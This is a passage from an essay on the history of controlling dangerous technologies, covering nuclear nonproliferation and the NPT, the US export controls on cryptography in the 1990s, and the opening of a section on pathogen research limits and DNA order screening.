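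The US government made its last major effort to suppress a nuclear secret in 1979. *The Progressive*, a small magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how hydrogen bombs work. Morland had pieced the explanation together from public sources and interviews. The government obtained an injunction from a federal judge, Robert Warren, who feared that a mistaken ruling in the magazine's favour could lead to nuclear annihilation. Six months later a local newspaper printed a letter by an amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, with much of the same information. The government dropped the case and the magazine published the article. By going to court, officials had also revealed that they thought Morland's account was worth suppressing. No country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb because of the article, which suggests that something other than the lack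 of an explanation was holding countries back.

### Why the material is the chokepoint

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form a uranium bomb needs. The rest is almost identical chemically, so a plant has to separate the two by a tiny difference in mass. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, so a reactor has to make it, and a separate plant has to extract it from the intensely radioactive spent fuel. These facilities are expensive, need unusual equipment, and are hard to hide completely.

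The American wartime budget for the atomic bomb shows that the main difficulty was producing the uranium and plutonium. According to figures in *Atomic Audit* (1998), a study of US nuclear spending edited by Stephen Schwartz, more than four-fifths of the money went to the two sites that produced these materials. Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the bombs, received about 4%.

In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment to test how far a country could get toward a nuclear bomb using only public knowledge. It hired young physicists with recent doctorates, no weapons experience and no access to classified information, and asked them to design a bomb with a militarily significant yield. They worked two at a time, with one replacement. To find out how a test would turn out, they described it in writing, and the laboratory's experts gave them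 an estimated result. By 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had a design that the laboratory judged would probably have exploded.

The experiment left out the hardest part, obtaining fissile material, which the physicists could assume their imaginary country had. No one built the device, either. The physicists were also well trained, had computers, and could get answers from experts, so their success is little evidence of what amateurs could do. But it is strong evidence that, for at least sixty years, secrecy about design has offered little protection against a state with a few good physicists.

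### International ownership

An American committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, had reached a similar conclusion in early 1946. A panel led by David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, did most of the work, with Robert Oppenheimer as its leading scientist. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report assumed that other countries would learn the science and focused on how to control the industry.

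The panel proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or control the world's uranium mines and operate every plant that made fissile material. Countries could still do research and use less dangerous materials. The panel rejected letting each country run its own plants under inspection because the same plant can supply reactors or bombs. Inspectors would have to judge intentions, and a government that expelled them would already have most of what it needed to build a bomb. Under the Authority, inspection would be much simpler, because any mine or enrichment plant outside its control would be a violation. The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so if one government seized those on its territory, its rivals would see it happen and have plants on their own territory.

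President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch softened the proposal on ownership of the mines and added a demand for swift punishment of violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the weapons and destroying the existing ones before discussing inspection. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but without Soviet support the plan was never adopted.

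Acheson thought the attack on the veto was a mistake. It gave Moscow an easy reason to refuse, but it probably wasn't decisive. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Even under the original report, he would have had to let an organisation with a Western majority run mines and factories on Soviet soil, while the United States kept its bombs for the time being and its knowledge permanently. The plan defined what to control better than anything that followed. It failed because neither government would trust the other to hold the weapons, or the means to make them, during the transition.

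### A treaty with inspections

Governments eventually accepted national plants under international inspection, the arrangement that the Acheson-Lilienthal panel had warned against. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957 to promote civil nuclear technology and check that nobody diverted it to weapons. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970.

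The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a bargain between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. The five states that had tested weapons before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep them but undertook to pursue disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspections, known as safeguards, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Business Today's *Iran moves to fast track exit from Nuclear Non Proliferation Treaty* explains that a member may leave with three months' notice if extraordinary circumstances threaten its supreme interests.

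Safeguards work much like a financial audit. Each state declares its nuclear material and the places that hold it. Plant operators keep accounts, and inspectors check them by counting, weighing and sampling. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved anything. The agency's unit of account is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material at which it can no longer rule out that somebody could make a bomb:

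| Material | One significant quantity | Usual target for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | Within 1 month, or 3 months if still in spent fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Within 1 month, or 3 months if still in spent fuel |
| Low-enriched uranium (below 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | Within 1 year |

The accounts work well for sealed fuel rods, which inspectors can count, but less well in plants that handle powders and liquids. The physicist Marvin Miller described this weakness in 1990. A plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% has an uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors then have to rely on cameras and on watching the process.

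After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors discovered that Saddam Hussein's government had been running a large secret weapons programme while passing its inspections. Some of it was close to buildings they had visited. This revealed a more serious gap. The IAEA had been checking what governments declared, and Iraq hadn't declared the programme. Since 1997 the agency has asked states to sign an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The protocol is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

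Supplier countries added export controls, laws that require a licence to send listed goods or knowledge abroad. In 1974 India, which had not signed the treaty, exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had provided for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on what to sell and under what conditions. After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, they extended their controls to dual-use equipment such as precision machine tools.

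Safeguards cost the IAEA roughly €150 million a year in the early 2020s, which is cheap by military standards. Enforcement can cost far more. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq partly to destroy a nuclear programme that, as they learned afterwards, no longer existed.

### Nine nuclear powers instead of twenty-five

In March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters that the world might have 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) lists nine today: Russia, the United States, France, Britain, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Six countries got the bomb in the 25 years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, but only four have done so in the 56 years since, including one that later gave it up.

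That country was South Africa, which built six bombs in secret, dismantled them around 1990 and then joined the treaty. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sent the Soviet weapons on their territory back to Russia by 1996, although Moscow had kept control over their use. Argentina, Brazil, Sweden, Switzerland, South Korea and Taiwan all explored building nuclear weapons and then dropped the idea. Libya gave up its programme in 2003.

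Some of the states that gave up nuclear weapons or weapons programmes were later attacked. Russia, the United States and Britain gave Ukraine assurances about its borders in 1994, and Russia invaded it twenty years later. NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, in 2011. Ukraine probably could not have used the weapons it inherited, and Libya was probably not close to having any, but other governments can still conclude that disarming is dangerous.

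The worst leak came through Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In the 1970s he worked for a Dutch firm that was helping to develop centrifuges for enriching uranium. He took designs and supplier lists to Pakistan and used them to build its enrichment plant. From the 1980s his network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, with companies and middlemen in several countries making and shipping the parts. Libya also received documents on weapon design. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and Khan confessed on television a few months later.

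A. Q. Khan's smuggling network operated for well over a decade, so the export rules clearly had gaps. Yet Libya, which had oil money, designs and crates of components, never got a working enrichment plant. A country that buys the equipment still needs engineers who can run thousands of delicate machines together, and that practical skill is harder to pass on than a blueprint.

North Korea showed that a country could build nuclear facilities while in the treaty and then use the exit clause, a flaw the Acheson-Lilienthal panel had foreseen. It joined in 1985, and in 1992 inspectors found discrepancies in its plutonium accounts. A deal with the United States froze its reactor from 1994 until 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and no other country was willing to go to war to stop it.

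### Was it the treaty?

A forecast like Kennedy's depends heavily on how many countries could build a bomb, but most countries able to build one have never wanted to. The political scientist Philipp Bleek counts roughly thirty states that have ever explored nuclear weapons. The treaty therefore accounts for at most part of the difference between the 25 nuclear-armed states in the forecast and the actual nine.

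Singh and Way's *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (2004) compared countries from 1945 onward and found that those with violent rivalries were more likely to seek nuclear weapons, while those allied with a great power were less likely to. The second finding fits cases such as West Germany and South Korea, which were under American protection. Allies could also be coerced. Gene Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015) argued that Washington got West Germany to give up its nuclear ambitions partly by threatening to withdraw that protection.

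The NPT's effect is hard to isolate because the countries most willing to sign it are those with no interest in the bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, tried to correct for this by using each state's record on other treaties to estimate how inclined it was to accept such commitments, then comparing states that were similarly inclined. NPT members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The correction depends on the accuracy of that estimate, and a government that signs most treaties gladly might still have private reasons for or against this one. But the result is evidence against the view that the treaty only records decisions states had already made.

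Threats of sanctions matter too, and are easy to underrate. Since the late 1970s, American law has required the government to cut aid to countries that import certain nuclear technology. Nicholas Miller pointed out in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that countries that depend on the United States have mostly been deterred from starting nuclear weapons programs. The countries that start anyway are those least dependent on the United States, so sanctions imposed on them usually fail, and anyone who looks only at those cases will conclude that sanctions never work.

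Some programmes went badly. In *Botching the Bomb* (2012), Jacques Hymans counted seven countries that began dedicated weapons projects before 1970, and all of them succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of ten that began later, only three had succeeded, and they took about 17 years. Hymans blames this decline on political leaders who interfered with their scientists. Export controls probably contributed too, and his comparison can't separate the two causes.

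All of these studies rely on a small number of cases, because few countries have tried to build nuclear weapons. When Mark Bell tested the usual explanations in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016), he found that most were poor at predicting cases outside the data used to fit them. The causes are also hard to separate, since Washington used its alliances to get countries to sign the treaty, and inspectors supply much of the evidence on which sanctions depend. It seems safe to say that the treaty helped, but it is much less likely that it would have worked without a superpower ready to protect some countries and punish others.

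### Would more nuclear states be safer?

Kenneth Waltz, an influential theorist of international relations, denied that the spread of nuclear weapons was bad. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981), he argued that states go to war when they expect to gain more than they lose. A government that attacks a nuclear-armed state risks losing its own cities, and he thought no conquest was worth even a small chance of that. He also thought a few warheads were enough for deterrence, as long as an attacker couldn't be sure of destroying them all. Waltz wanted the weapons to spread slowly, so that states had time to get used to them. In 2012 he argued that an Iranian bomb would balance Israel's and make the Middle East more stable.

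Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, replied that military organisations, not rational states, control nuclear weapons. Officers may favour a preventive war while the enemy is still weak, as some American generals did in the early 1950s, or may leave their weapons open to a surprise attack. Complicated systems also have accidents. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at an air base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and shot at it, setting off alarms at other bases. The wrong alarm rang at a base in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to their nuclear-armed fighters, believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

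Sagan and Waltz could each cite India and Pakistan in support of his view. In 1999, a year after both countries had tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held Kashmir, and more than a thousand soldiers died in the fighting that followed. Sagan could argue that the bomb hadn't prevented a war and may have emboldened Pakistan's generals to start one, while Waltz could point out that the war stayed small.

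The absence of nuclear war between nuclear-armed states is weaker evidence for Waltz than it seems. If the chance of such a war had been 1% every year since the Soviet test, the world would still have had a 46% chance of getting through the 77 years to 2026 without one. Nine nuclear states also form 36 pairs that could fight each other, and 25 would form 300. Most of those pairs have no quarrel, but each new pair adds another opportunity for an accident like the one in Wisconsin, often between neighbours whose missiles could reach each other in minutes. Waltz may be right about how cautious leaders become, but a single failure of the kind Sagan describes could still lead to nuclear war.

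### The complaint about privilege

The treaty allows five states to have nuclear weapons and forbids them to all other members. Jaswant Singh, soon to be India's foreign minister, called this "nuclear apartheid" in 1998, shortly after India's nuclear tests. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, made up of exporting countries, exempted India from its rule that customers must accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities. This seemed to reward India for staying outside the treaty. Israel never joined either, and the United States has put little pressure on it to do so.

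Defenders of the treaty can point to large cuts in nuclear arsenals. The world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted 12,241 in January 2025, according to Geo News. But Russia and the United States held about 90% of them. If nuclear weapons put the human species at risk, the risk comes mainly from arsenals that the treaty permits. Nonproliferation has kept down the number of countries that could start a nuclear war, but Russia and the United States can still wage the largest one. Many non-nuclear states lost patience and negotiated a separate treaty banning the weapons, which took effect in 2021, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it.

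The Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain now looks worse to the states without nuclear weapons. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. President Trump rejected Vladimir Putin's offer to keep respecting its main limits, as Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) recounts. Trump wants a deal that includes China, which has little reason to accept equal limits. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, compared with over 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. The three leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported no timetable and no plans for arms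 control talks.

The NPT's members meet every few years to review it, and in May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. In the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), diplomats described a dispute over a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the sentence. Iran rejected it and objected that the drafters had removed a condemnation of the attacks on its nuclear sites. The drafters had also removed a call for Washington and Moscow to negotiate a successor to New START. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". That may be too gloomy, since the treaty stays in force without a final document and the last successful conference, in 2010, didn't prevent these problems. Still, the members can no longer agree on a text,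 even after the drafters remove its most contentious parts.

### Iran and the uranium nobody can find

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. According to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three of Iran's enrichment plants.

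Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. This contains up to about 265 kg of uranium-235, or ten significant quantities, although Iran would have to enrich it further to reach the usual weapons grade of about 90%. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site, but it hasn't been able to check. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in late June 2025. Since then it has let inspectors into some undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power station, but not the bombed ones.

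A second and longer war began on 28 February 2026, when American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. The heavy fighting eased in April, but no agreement on the nuclear programme followed. In September the IAEA's board voted by 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, which had imposed sanctions after the board's last such report, in 2006. Russia and China voted against the new referral, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) judged action by the Council unlikely, since either country can veto it.

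The case for the strikes is that they destroyed the chokepoint equipment. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026), Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council in October that his agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged plants since June 2025. But with inspectors shut out, he can vouch only for what is visible from a distance, and a small plant elsewhere might not be visible.

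The strikes also left inspectors unable to check the material. Before June 2025 they had been in Iranian facilities almost every day. In a report of 13 November 2026, quoted in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, Grossi wrote that the agency could not conclude that "there has been no diversion" of declared material. The agency had also lost track of about 8,600 kg of less enriched uranium. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that an earlier attack, Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981, pushed Saddam Hussein into the secret weapons programme that inspectors then missed for a decade.

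Iran says it isn't seeking a bomb. At the end of November, its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Some members of parliament want to leave the NPT. One of them, Ebrahim Rezaei, argued in Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* that the treaty had not protected Iran from attack by nuclear powers. By mid-November, the government had not decided to leave. To withdraw, it would have to give three months' notice, after which the IAEA would lose its treaty right to look for the missing uranium.

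## Cryptography: a restriction that was abandoned

For decades the United States used export controls to keep strong encryption from spreading, and in 2000 it largely gave up. The case belongs beside nuclear weapons because it is the example critics most often cite to show that restricting software fails, although nobody claimed that encryption could kill millions of people. Kapoor and Narayanan cite it as a warning about AI in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

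Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. If the method has no other weakness, an eavesdropper has to try one key after another, and each extra bit (binary digit) in the key doubles the number of possible keys.

### Encryption as a munition

In the early Cold War hardly anyone except armies, spies and diplomats used serious cryptography, so the US government put all of it on the munitions list, which covers goods that need an arms-export licence. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) describes a process in which exporters needed a separate licence for each sale and had to name the final customer. Approval could take months. Officials could refuse a licence without considering whether the customer could buy something just as good elsewhere, though they had to consider this for dual-use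 goods such as copying machines. The State Department made the decisions on the advice of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Diffie and Landau opposed the controls and worked for Sun Microsystems, which had a commercial interest in ending them.

Cryptography became a civilian subject in the 1970s. In 1976 Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met communicate secretly over a line that others can tap. A year later the government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a method IBM had developed that used a 56-bit key. Officials tried to restrain the research. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), an NSA employee unofficially warned an engineering society that a talk by Hellman's group at Stanford might break the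 export laws. The talk went ahead after the university's lawyers reviewed the matter. The NSA also hoped for legal power over publication, like the "born secret" rule for nuclear weapons, but a committee of academics offered only to let authors submit their papers voluntarily.

The government had more power over products. American computer companies made more than half their sales abroad, and it was expensive to maintain a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else, especially when the two had to work together. Many companies therefore sold weak encryption at home too. Congress never restricted what Americans could use, but the export rules had much the same effect.

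In 1992 the NSA agreed to quickly approve products that used either of two permitted encryption methods with a key of at most 40 bits. Such a key has about a trillion possible values, and a personal computer of the time could crack it in about a month. A 56-bit key would have taken the same computer more than 5,000 years. Businesses needed to keep plans and personnel records secret for longer than a month, so 40 bits was too weak for them. Diffie and Landau point out that even 40 bits could have caused the NSA trouble. Its equipment had to pick out the intercepted messages worth recording in a fraction of a second. While encryption was rare, encrypted messages stood out as interesting, but if a few percent of the world's traffic had used even weak encryption, the NSA could no longer have sorted the traffic.

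### PGP, and source code in books

In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email with keys far longer than the export limit. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years under the arms-export law, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him or giving a reason.

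By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code, the human-readable text of the program, as a book in a typeface that was easy to scan. The government didn't try to stop it. Officials accepted that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protected code on paper, but insisted that the same code needed an export licence in electronic form. In 1994 the State Department had let another programmer, Philip Karn, export a textbook, *Applied Cryptography*, but not a floppy disk containing the code printed in it. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of printed pages of a newer version of PGP and put a working program online, without breaking American law.

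### The Clipper chip

While prosecutors were investigating Zimmermann, the government proposed a compromise called the Clipper chip. In 1992 AT&T had announced a device that would encrypt phone calls with DES, and officials feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The NSA hurriedly designed the chip as an alternative, and AT&T agreed to use it. In April 1993 the White House presented the chip as strong encryption that companies could export freely.

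The chip used an 80-bit key, but the government kept a means of reading every call. Each chip had its own permanent key, which the government stored in two halves, one at the Treasury and the other at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data containing the key for that call, encrypted with the permanent key. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could record the block, obtain both halves of the permanent key and decrypt the call. To stop users from leaving the block out, the chip at the other end would not decrypt anything until it received a block that passed a validity check.

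Matt Blaze, a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, examined that check on a related device that the NSA had given him. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that it was only 16 bits long, which allows 65,536 values. A user could try meaningless blocks until one happened to pass. The two callers would then have strong encryption, with a block that was useless to the police.

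NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, issued in June 1994, correctly replied that the trick was useless for phone calls, since by Blaze's own figures it could take 28 minutes. But NIST added that anyone who wanted to avoid surveillance would choose something simpler, such as a device without the government's key or a second layer of encryption. Critics had been saying this since the chip was announced, and it was a more serious problem than the flaw, because a careful criminal had no reason to buy the one phone that the police had promised they could tap.

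Accounts differ on how much Blaze's discovery mattered. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a report that opposes government access to encrypted messages, calls it the death blow. Blaze thinks the scheme would have failed anyway. A database of everyone's keys would have been an attractive target for spies, and the scheme required special hardware just as software was making encryption almost free. It was also unpopular. Of 320 comments NIST received, two were favourable, and 80% of Americans polled in March 1994 opposed it.

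### What the courts settled

Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program and wanted to publish it online. He sued in 1995, arguing that requiring a licence to publish code was a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get permission before they speak. He won in the district court and, in May 1999, in a federal appeals court. But the appeals court then withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear *Bernstein v. United States*. The rehearing never took place, because the government relaxed the rules in January 2000, and the case ended without a final ruling.

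Another appeals court held in 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code, but it didn't decide whether the export rules violated that protection. A year later a third appeals court agreed that code is speech but still upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs, because the program also performed a function. Code therefore has some protection, but it is limited, and it is less clear whether it covers the weights of an AI model, which nobody can read as they would a program. Kapoor and Narayanan credit court rulings and executive action with ending the encryption controls. The courts put pressure on the government, but no final judgment forced it to act.

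### How the controls ended

The government retreated in stages:

| Date | What companies could export without the full licensing process |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Products using two approved methods, with keys of up to 40 bits |
| 1997 | 56-bit DES products, if the company promised to develop a way to recover users' keys |
| September 1998 | Most products with keys of up to 56 bits, without that promise |
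| January 2000 | Retail products with keys of any length, after a single government review |

The offer of 56 bits came too late. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had cracked a DES message in 56 hours with a machine that cost about $250,000. By then, customers wanted 128-bit keys, which cost no more to use.

A panel of the National Academies had recommended looser controls in 1996, concluding that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm. Congress had commissioned the study, and 13 of the 16 experts held security clearances, so most of the panel could see the secret evidence. The administration took little notice until 1999, when a bill to loosen the controls passed five committees of the House of Representatives. Vice President Al Gore, who was running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support, then announced the new rules. By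 changing the regulations itself, the administration kept the legal power to tighten them again. Some controls survived, mainly on sales to foreign governments and on equipment that protects national communication networks, which were the NSA's main targets.

### Weak encryption fifteen years later

In the 1990s, engineers built support for weak "export-grade" encryption, as well as the strong kind, into the protocol that protects web connections. After 2000 nobody needed the weak option, but many servers still accepted it to stay compatible with old software. In March 2015, researchers announced an attack they named FREAK. An attacker who could intercept a connection could make a vulnerable browser and server use export-grade encryption, then break it and read or alter the data they exchanged.

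Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet to count the exposed servers. On the day of the announcement, 36.7% of secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates still accepted the weak encryption. Among the million most popular domain names, the figure was 9.6%. A week later, 6.5% of trusted servers still accepted it, and the exposed sites still included those of the US Senate and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

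In May of that year, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) reported a related attack, Logjam, that exploited a different export-grade option. It affected 8.4% of the top million domains, 3.4% of sites with trusted certificates, and about 15% of the mail servers that offered encryption.

These figures count vulnerable servers, so they don't show how much anyone stole. Engineers share the blame, because they left the obsolete option on for 15 years and some browsers had bugs that made FREAK possible. Still, Adrian (2016) argues in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted the rules before engineers designed the protocol. The people at risk in 2015 included Americans, whose security the export rules were never meant to weaken. Kehl and colleagues add that experts in the mid-1990s expected the rules to cost American companies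 billions of dollars in sales.

### What the police and spies lost

The government had a serious argument. Courts have long allowed the police to listen to suspects' calls, and officials warned that strong encryption in every telephone would make a valid warrant useless against terrorists, drug dealers and child abusers. Intelligence agencies feared losing their ability to search foreign communications in bulk, but they could hardly say so in public because many of the targets were friendly countries.

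For a decade after 2000, police fears looked exaggerated. Blaze cites the 2010 federal wiretap report, in which investigators met encryption in 6 of 3,194 cases. It did not prevent them from getting evidence in any of them. Investigators could often get the unencrypted text from a suspect's computer or from a company that stored it. A 1994 law had also helped the police by requiring telephone companies to build wiretapping into their networks.

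Those numbers are now badly out of date. Apple and Google began encrypting phones by default in 2014, and James Comey, then director of the FBI, complained that this would let people "place themselves beyond the law". Messaging services also adopted end-to-end encryption, which prevents the company carrying a message from reading it. By 2020 the wiretap reports listed hundreds of encrypted intercepts a year, most of which investigators could not decipher. That is probably an undercount, because the police have little reason to request a wiretap they expect to be useless. The loss that officials predicted did happen, but much later than they had expected, and investigators found ways around some of it.

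The effect on intelligence agencies is harder to judge, since they don't publish their failures. Diffie and Landau found no evidence that encryption contributed to the failure to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001, and a senator's proposal for new controls soon after the attacks won no support. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) concluded from leaked NSA documents that the agency may have been able to read much of the traffic on encrypted private networks. If so, stronger keys had not blocked the agency's access as completely as it feared.

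Foreign spies can also exploit access built for the police. In 2024 American officials disclosed that hackers linked to China had broken into several US telephone companies, and reportedly into the systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps. Officials then advised people to protect themselves with encrypted messaging, although the US government had spent the 1990s discouraging strong encryption.

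### Why control failed

Someone who obtains an encryption program needs only an ordinary computer to use it, so governments can't restrict encryption by controlling a physical material, as they can restrict nuclear weapons by controlling enriched uranium. Once PGP was on servers in several countries, intercepting copies could no longer stop it from spreading.

Controlling American companies was not enough, because programmers in Europe and Asia could write encryption software themselves or add it to American programs distributed without it. Open-source software, whose code anyone can read and change, made this much easier. The export rules depended on each product having a manufacturer whom officials could hold responsible, but open-source programs often came from loose groups of volunteers in many countries. The United States tried to get other governments to adopt similar limits, and in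 1998 it won an agreement among 33 countries to control exports of mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits. But reports that the United States was intercepting business communications in Europe turned governments there against the policy. In June 2000 the European Union announced that it would end controls on encryption exports among its members and to close trading partners.

Commercial demand probably did most to end the policy. In 1950 the controls cost American companies almost nothing, because they had few foreign customers for encryption. By the late 1990s online shops and banks needed it, and a large industry was lobbying against the rules. The government also wanted to buy secure commercial software instead of paying for custom products. Constitutional protection made the controls riskier to enforce, because the court in *Bernstein* could have struck down those on source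 code, but this protection constrained only the American government.

Diffie and Landau judge that the controls succeeded for forty of their fifty years. That is generous, because for much of that time hardly any civilians wanted encryption. Counting from 1977, when DES made a good method public, control lasted 14 years against people willing to look for strong encryption, who could get PGP from 1991, and about 23 years against people who used whatever came with their computers. The longer delay for this second group helped the NSA, which wanted most of the world's traffic to stay easy to read. It helped the police much less, because the criminals with most to hide had the best reason to install PGP.

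### Do prohibitions only postpone?

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, uses cases like this to argue in *What Technology Wants* (2010) that a technology banned in one place tends to flourish in another, so prohibitions only delay its spread. One of his examples is Japan, whose rulers kept guns scarce for more than two hundred years before the country rearmed in the nineteenth century.

Encryption fits Kelly's claim well, but the claim is hard to refute because he can say of any ban still in force that it hasn't ended yet. Two centuries is also a long delay, and a much shorter one may be enough if somebody uses it to build a defence.

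*Paths Untaken* (2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, collects evidence on the other side. It argues that people hold back from or abandon technologies more often than the usual story of unstoppable progress suggests. Some cases are well known, such as the countries that explored nuclear weapons and then dropped the idea, but others are mostly forgotten. The United States and the Soviet Union both tested nuclear explosions for civil engineering, including digging canals, and eventually stopped. In 1995 governments agreed to ban lasers designed to blind soldiers before any army had made them a standard weapon. These cases are easy to overlook because a technology that nobody builds leaves little for historians to study.

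Restraint of this kind shows that technologies don't inevitably spread, but not that the American government could have kept control of encryption. Nuclear canal-digging was expensive, contaminated the ground and had few customers, so it was easy to give up. Encryption was cheap, millions of people benefited from it, and one person could copy it in seconds. Kelly's rule works best for technologies like encryption. Maas's examples offer the most hope for restraint where demand is weak or a project needs money and facilities that only a state can provide.

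### What carries over to deadlier technologies

Any danger that consists mainly of information is also easy to copy. A government that wants to keep a pathogen's genome or a computer program secret has to act before publication, because afterwards it faces the same problem as the officials who tried to contain PGP. As with cryptography, foreign suppliers can undermine a restriction wherever several countries have the necessary skills, and industry will press against it if the technology has profitable peaceful uses.

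The biggest difference between encryption and a method for making a contagious pathogen is the offence-defence balance. Encryption is mainly a defence. Its spread made things harder for burglars and spies, though the police lost some evidence. Spreading a method for making a pathogen would not protect anyone in the same way. The National Academies panel could decide that wide use of encryption was better on balance, but we can't infer anything from that judgement about a technology whose misuse could kill millions of people.

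Many deadly technologies also require physical work after the information has leaked. Someone with a genome sequence still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and authorities can restrict some of those. Courts and legislators might also accept stricter rules for these technologies, as the judge in the *Progressive* case did.

Higher stakes can justify even a restriction that some people evade, but only if it stops some of the dangerous people from getting the technology. The encryption controls mainly stopped people who weren't trying to evade them.

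## Dangerous pathogens: research limits and screening of DNA orders

A virus's published genome, its full genetic sequence, is as easy to copy as an encryption program, but it can't infect anyone until someone uses it to make a working virus. Authorities have tried to restrict both the information and the physical work by limiting which experiments scientists do and publish, and by having DNA manufacturers check what they sell and to whom.

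### Why one misuse could be enough

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, makes the best-known case for restriction. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) he concluded that pandemic viruses would be harder to contain than nuclear weapons. A nuclear bomb destroys one city and requires uranium or plutonium, whereas a pandemic virus copies itself, so a single release can reach every country. Scientists in southern Africa reported the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus in late November 2021, for example, and within about two months it was dominant in most of the world. The United States didn't authorise a vaccine updated for Omicron until August 2022.

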